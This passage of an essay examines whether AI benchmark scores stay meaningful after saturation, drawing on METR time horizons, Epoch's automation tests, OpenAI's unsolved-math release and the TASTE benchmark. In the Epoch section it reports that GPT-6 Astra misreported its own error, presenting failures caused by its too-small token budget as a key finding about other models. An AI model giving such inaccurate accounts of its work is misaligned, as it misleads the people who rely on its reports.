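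Rebuilding an index also means that scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on the July version and Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the October version, but this does not make GPT-5.6 Sol the better model. Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index to follow models on a continuous scale. That index has to rely on assumptions like those the Epoch Capabilities Index makes about how different benchmarks relate to each other.

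### Reading how models solve what they all solve

Researchers could instead keep the old questions and look at more than whether the answer is right. Two models may both solve a problem, but one may go straight to the answer while the other tries several dead ends first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by a team from LASR Labs, the UK AISI and several other institutions, tests whether such differences predict how well a model will do on harder problems.

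The team simulated saturation using past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. A question counted as saturated if the three best models in the earlier group had all solved it. The team estimated each model's true ability by applying item response theory to the remaining, harder questions. They then tried to predict that ability from the transcripts (the full records of a model's work) of saturated questions that the model had answered correctly. They did this for 16 models, using questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

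The baseline gave every new model the average ability of the earlier group, because a model's score on questions it has solved contains no information about its ability. The method that worked best was pairwise judging, in which another language model compares two transcripts and decides which suggests greater ability. The team used the earlier models, whose abilities they knew, to convert these verdicts into an ability estimate.

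| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Converting the transcript's text into numbers (embedding) | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Scoring each transcript on its own | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Simple features, such as length | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error more than fivefold, which reduces the typical error by a little over half. It was the only method that beat the baseline significantly overall, and its advantage was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than those of the previous half-year. Some of the improvement may come from the judge detecting that the new models are better in general. Ranking models released in the same month would be a harder test, and it is what people usually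 want from a saturated benchmark.

Much of the useful evidence was in the models' reasoning. When the team hid it, the squared error in coding, cybersecurity and science was three to four times as high. This is a problem in practice because companies often keep the reasoning of their best models private. In coding, however, pairwise judging without the reasoning still beat the baseline for all six closed models the team tried.

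The method predicted the ability of the first reasoning models poorly. When the team used models from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of models from early 2025, the squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge's estimates for the reasoning models were two to three units of θ too low. That would be 30 to 45 points on the IQ scale, though a unit of θ here describes differences among AI models, not people. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error, but the drop could have been due to chance, and the error was still far larger than for the ordinary models.

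Measurement invariance had failed, because similar work on an easy problem no longer indicated similar ability on a hard one. The team could not have detected the error from the transcripts of solved questions, and found it only because they also had results on harder questions. Anyone using this method on a new kind of model will therefore still need at least a few questions that the model might fail.

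## Comparisons of AI scores with real work and unsolved problems

Follow-up studies of gifted children compared test scores with doctorates and patents, which were not designed as tests. The equivalent question for AI is whether models with higher benchmark scores also do better work. Zhu's study of economic benchmarks predicted scores on some benchmarks from scores on others, so it did not quite answer this question.

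### Criteria above human level

The criterion used to validate a test usually depends on someone who can recognise good work. Teachers could judge whether the first intelligence tests gave sensible results because they know more than ten-year-olds. Human judgement stops working as a criterion once a model outperforms most of the people who might grade it. A grader may reject a correct argument because it is unfamiliar, or accept a wrong one because it is too long to follow. Nobody can yet explain a rising benchmark score the way physicists eventually explained why the mercury in a thermometer expands.

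People can still check some results they could not have produced, such as a proof or a faster program. They can also look at what an organisation achieves with its models' help, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

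Building a better model is real work, so this is some evidence that higher scores bring practical gains. But the doubling refers to progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the criterion is not really independent of the tests. Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that the index has equal intervals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

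### METR's longer tasks

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. According to a METR (2026) progress report, METR originally calculated time horizons mostly from tasks that took people eight hours or less, and the best models had become too capable for those tasks. On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new collection of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The collection includes tasks that should take people far longer, and more open-ended tasks from AI research.

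*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and errors in them could distort the trend. For example, models might move from short tasks to long ones over a year. If the times for the short tasks were right but the estimates for the long tasks were double the true times, one of that year's doublings would come from the error, and the true doubling time would be about five months.

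Changing the tasks can also change the trend, even if the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its earlier collection of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The new figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so it does not show that progress has slowed or sped up.

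Ordinary errors in the human times seem to affect the trend in AI time horizons less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR estimated.

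Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models are now well past that range, so the unevenness affects measurements of their earlier progress more than those of their recent gains.

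METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR still described Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar was therefore presumably lower than an evaluation METR's staff would want to run. It is also hard to judge how badly the models did without knowing how many of their colleagues' designs the same researchers would reject, since many human research ideas fail. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

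One explanation for the weaker results is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check success, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague and may take years to appear. Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that a computer can grade. Training may therefore improve models most on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks, and the scores would then overstate what models can do on other tasks.

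The same contrast appears in METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, mainly because it did well on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

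### Assignments inside OpenAI and Google

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how AI agents did on tasks that the company's researchers had delegated to them. The agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI had announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents can evidently do some tasks of that length and still fail at about half of those that take two to four hours.

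Success also varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A simple division between checkable work and judgement does not explain this difference, because agents did worse on inference code, which either runs correctly or doesn't, than on watching training runs for trouble, which takes some judgement.

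The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates the time horizon of agents, meaning the length of task they can complete 80 per cent of the time. The horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam also estimated the same models' horizons by converting their ECI scores into METR's units, which gave about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

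Part of the gap between 16 minutes and a working week is due to the higher success rate required for the 16-minute figure. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures reaches 50 per cent success at a little over two hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra, if it is for the usual 50 per cent success rate, is still about 18 times as long as that.

Much of the remaining gap could come from measuring task length by different people's working time. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, and METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders on METR's code. A job that takes an insider two hours might therefore take an outsider 20 hours. But familiarity would not explain why the gap is growing. Faisal reports Naam's finding that it has roughly tripled since June. One possible reason is that tasks of the same length have become harder, since OpenAI says its researchers now give agents more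 complex work.

Naam also responds to the objection that some real assignments are impossible, for example because the necessary data do not exist. If 15 per cent of assignments were impossible, an agent would have to complete about 94 per cent of the others to meet an 80 per cent standard. If more than 20 per cent were impossible, no agent could meet that standard, however able.

### Epoch AI's employee standard

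In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on five kinds of work that staff regularly do at Epoch, which makes the ECI. The work included graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they expect of an employee, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

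These were also the top two models on the ECI when GPT-6 Astra came out, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If ECI scores were unrelated to quality of work, the same two models out of six would lead both lists about one time in 15, so this is mild evidence that higher scores go with better work.

A single index hides differences between kinds of work. On separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have a similar profile. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering. The study averaged only 19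 tasks per field, so its software engineering result would be weak evidence without the earlier ECI scores.

A model that meets 65 per cent of the requirements may be meeting the easier ones, so it is not necessarily 65 per cent of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher would probably have noticed the mistake, and a reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

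The average also leaves out a basic chart-making task that models can now do. Epoch removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks for this reason, the average could stay near 65 per cent even as models do more of the work.

When Hong repeated the comparison in November, all six models still fell short of the employee standard, including the index's new leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can therefore lead the index and still need a person to correct its work. The result applies to one research institute, whose staff chose the tasks and set the standard, so the standard partly reflects their own preferences, such as their taste in graphics.

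### Four thousand unsolved problems

A model that only matched people could not get a top score on a test made of unsolved mathematics problems, since no person has solved them. These problems also have no answer key that could leak into the training data. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

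About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but that is much easier than finding the proof, so the grader does not need to be as good at mathematics as the model.

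These results show that a model has done something nobody had done before, which an exam with a known answer key cannot show. They would be valuable to mathematicians whatever they implied about intelligence, and they are good evidence against the idea that high scores in mathematics come only from memorised answers.

Unsolved problems are much harder to turn into a score. The model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems, but that percentage depends on which problems OpenAI tried. Nobody can estimate an unsolved problem's difficulty beforehand, because everybody who tried it has failed. Hundreds of specialists may have worked on it for decades, or three people for a week. A list with more neglected problems would probably have given a higher success rate. The failures are also weak evidence about the model's ability, because some of the remaining 3,600 or so problems may have no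 solution of the kind their authors hoped for.

An unsolved problem is also a fair test only until someone publishes a solution. After OpenAI published its solutions, a later model could learn them in training or look them up. If another company's model then solved 100 of the remaining problems, it might be better than OpenAI's, or OpenAI's might have solved the same 100 on a second attempt. To compare the two fairly, somebody would have to give both models the same problems before either company published any solutions.

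No human has attempted the same 4,000 problems with a short time for each, although mathematicians have spent years on single problems. The model's results may therefore depend considerably on breadth and speed. A specialist might have solved some of the 372 problems in a few weeks, but the right specialist may never have looked at them.

Reports of individual successes are even harder to use as measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One can't calculate even a crude success rate without knowing how many problems people gave it. OpenAI's release is much more informative because it includes the number of attempts, about 4,000.

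### Choosing between research proposals

Mathematicians may disagree about which problems are worth solving, but they seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is correct. AI safety research more often depends on opinions that nobody can check quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

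Before the discussion, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for revised preferences that they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with estimated agreement of 77 per cent. This selection favours people over models because it removes the pairs that people found hardest to choose between.

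The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, so the model may have been guessing. Its score was also the highest of several, and if ten models all guessed independently, the highest score would average about 58 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which do very well on general benchmarks, scored near chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

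The researchers' labels must contain errors too. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, a label and a second researcher are equally likely to be right, and their errors are independent. Each would then have to be right about 87 per cent of the time for them to agree 77 per cent of the time.

| Judge's chance of picking the better proposal | Expected agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
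| 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 64% | 60%, Fable 5's score |
| 87% | 77%, the researchers' estimate |
| 100% | 87% |

Errors in the labels therefore reduce the measured gap between Fable 5 and the researchers but do not cause it. Even at the top of its interval, Fable 5 would pick the better proposal only about 77 per cent of the time. The table also shows that TASTE could not identify a model with better judgement than the experts, because a perfect judge would score 87 per cent and a model that had learned to imitate the researchers, including their shared mistakes, could score higher.

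### Missing judgement or poor measurement

These results could mean that models are weak at judgement and that ordinary benchmarks, which leave it out, suffer from construct underrepresentation. They could also mean that tests of judgement are still too small and unreliable to show how good models are.

TASTE fits the second reading better. Its intervals are too wide to rank the models, and its labels record what a few researchers preferred after a short discussion. But some of the errors may be systematic. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, fewer than guessing would usually give. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to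 how directly each one answers it. Better instructions might correct this, in which case the low score would be a poor measure of what the model could do.

Epoch's and METR's results are better evidence that benchmarks leave something out. GPT-6 Astra's token budget was a mistake that people can recognise without a panel of experts. The two organisations used different tasks and graders, and both found models weaker at open-ended work than at clearly defined work. The way companies train models is a plausible cause of this difference. But METR has few open-ended tasks, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that Faisal quotes, that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify.

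The first reading therefore seems more likely for the leading models of late 2026, though "judgement" may not be a single ability. Designing an evaluation, laying out a chart and choosing between proposals could draw on different skills. Nobody has shown that models that do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on the others, and TASTE would be of little use in such a study while most models score near chance on it. If TASTE had 1,000 pairs, the confidence interval around a score of 60 per cent would narrow to about three points either way.

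The researchers' opinions could be wrong no matter how many pairs were used. To check them, somebody would have to carry out both proposals in a pair and compare the results. This would take months of work for each pair, and many pairs would be needed to learn whose choices were better, because a good proposal can still fail through bad luck.
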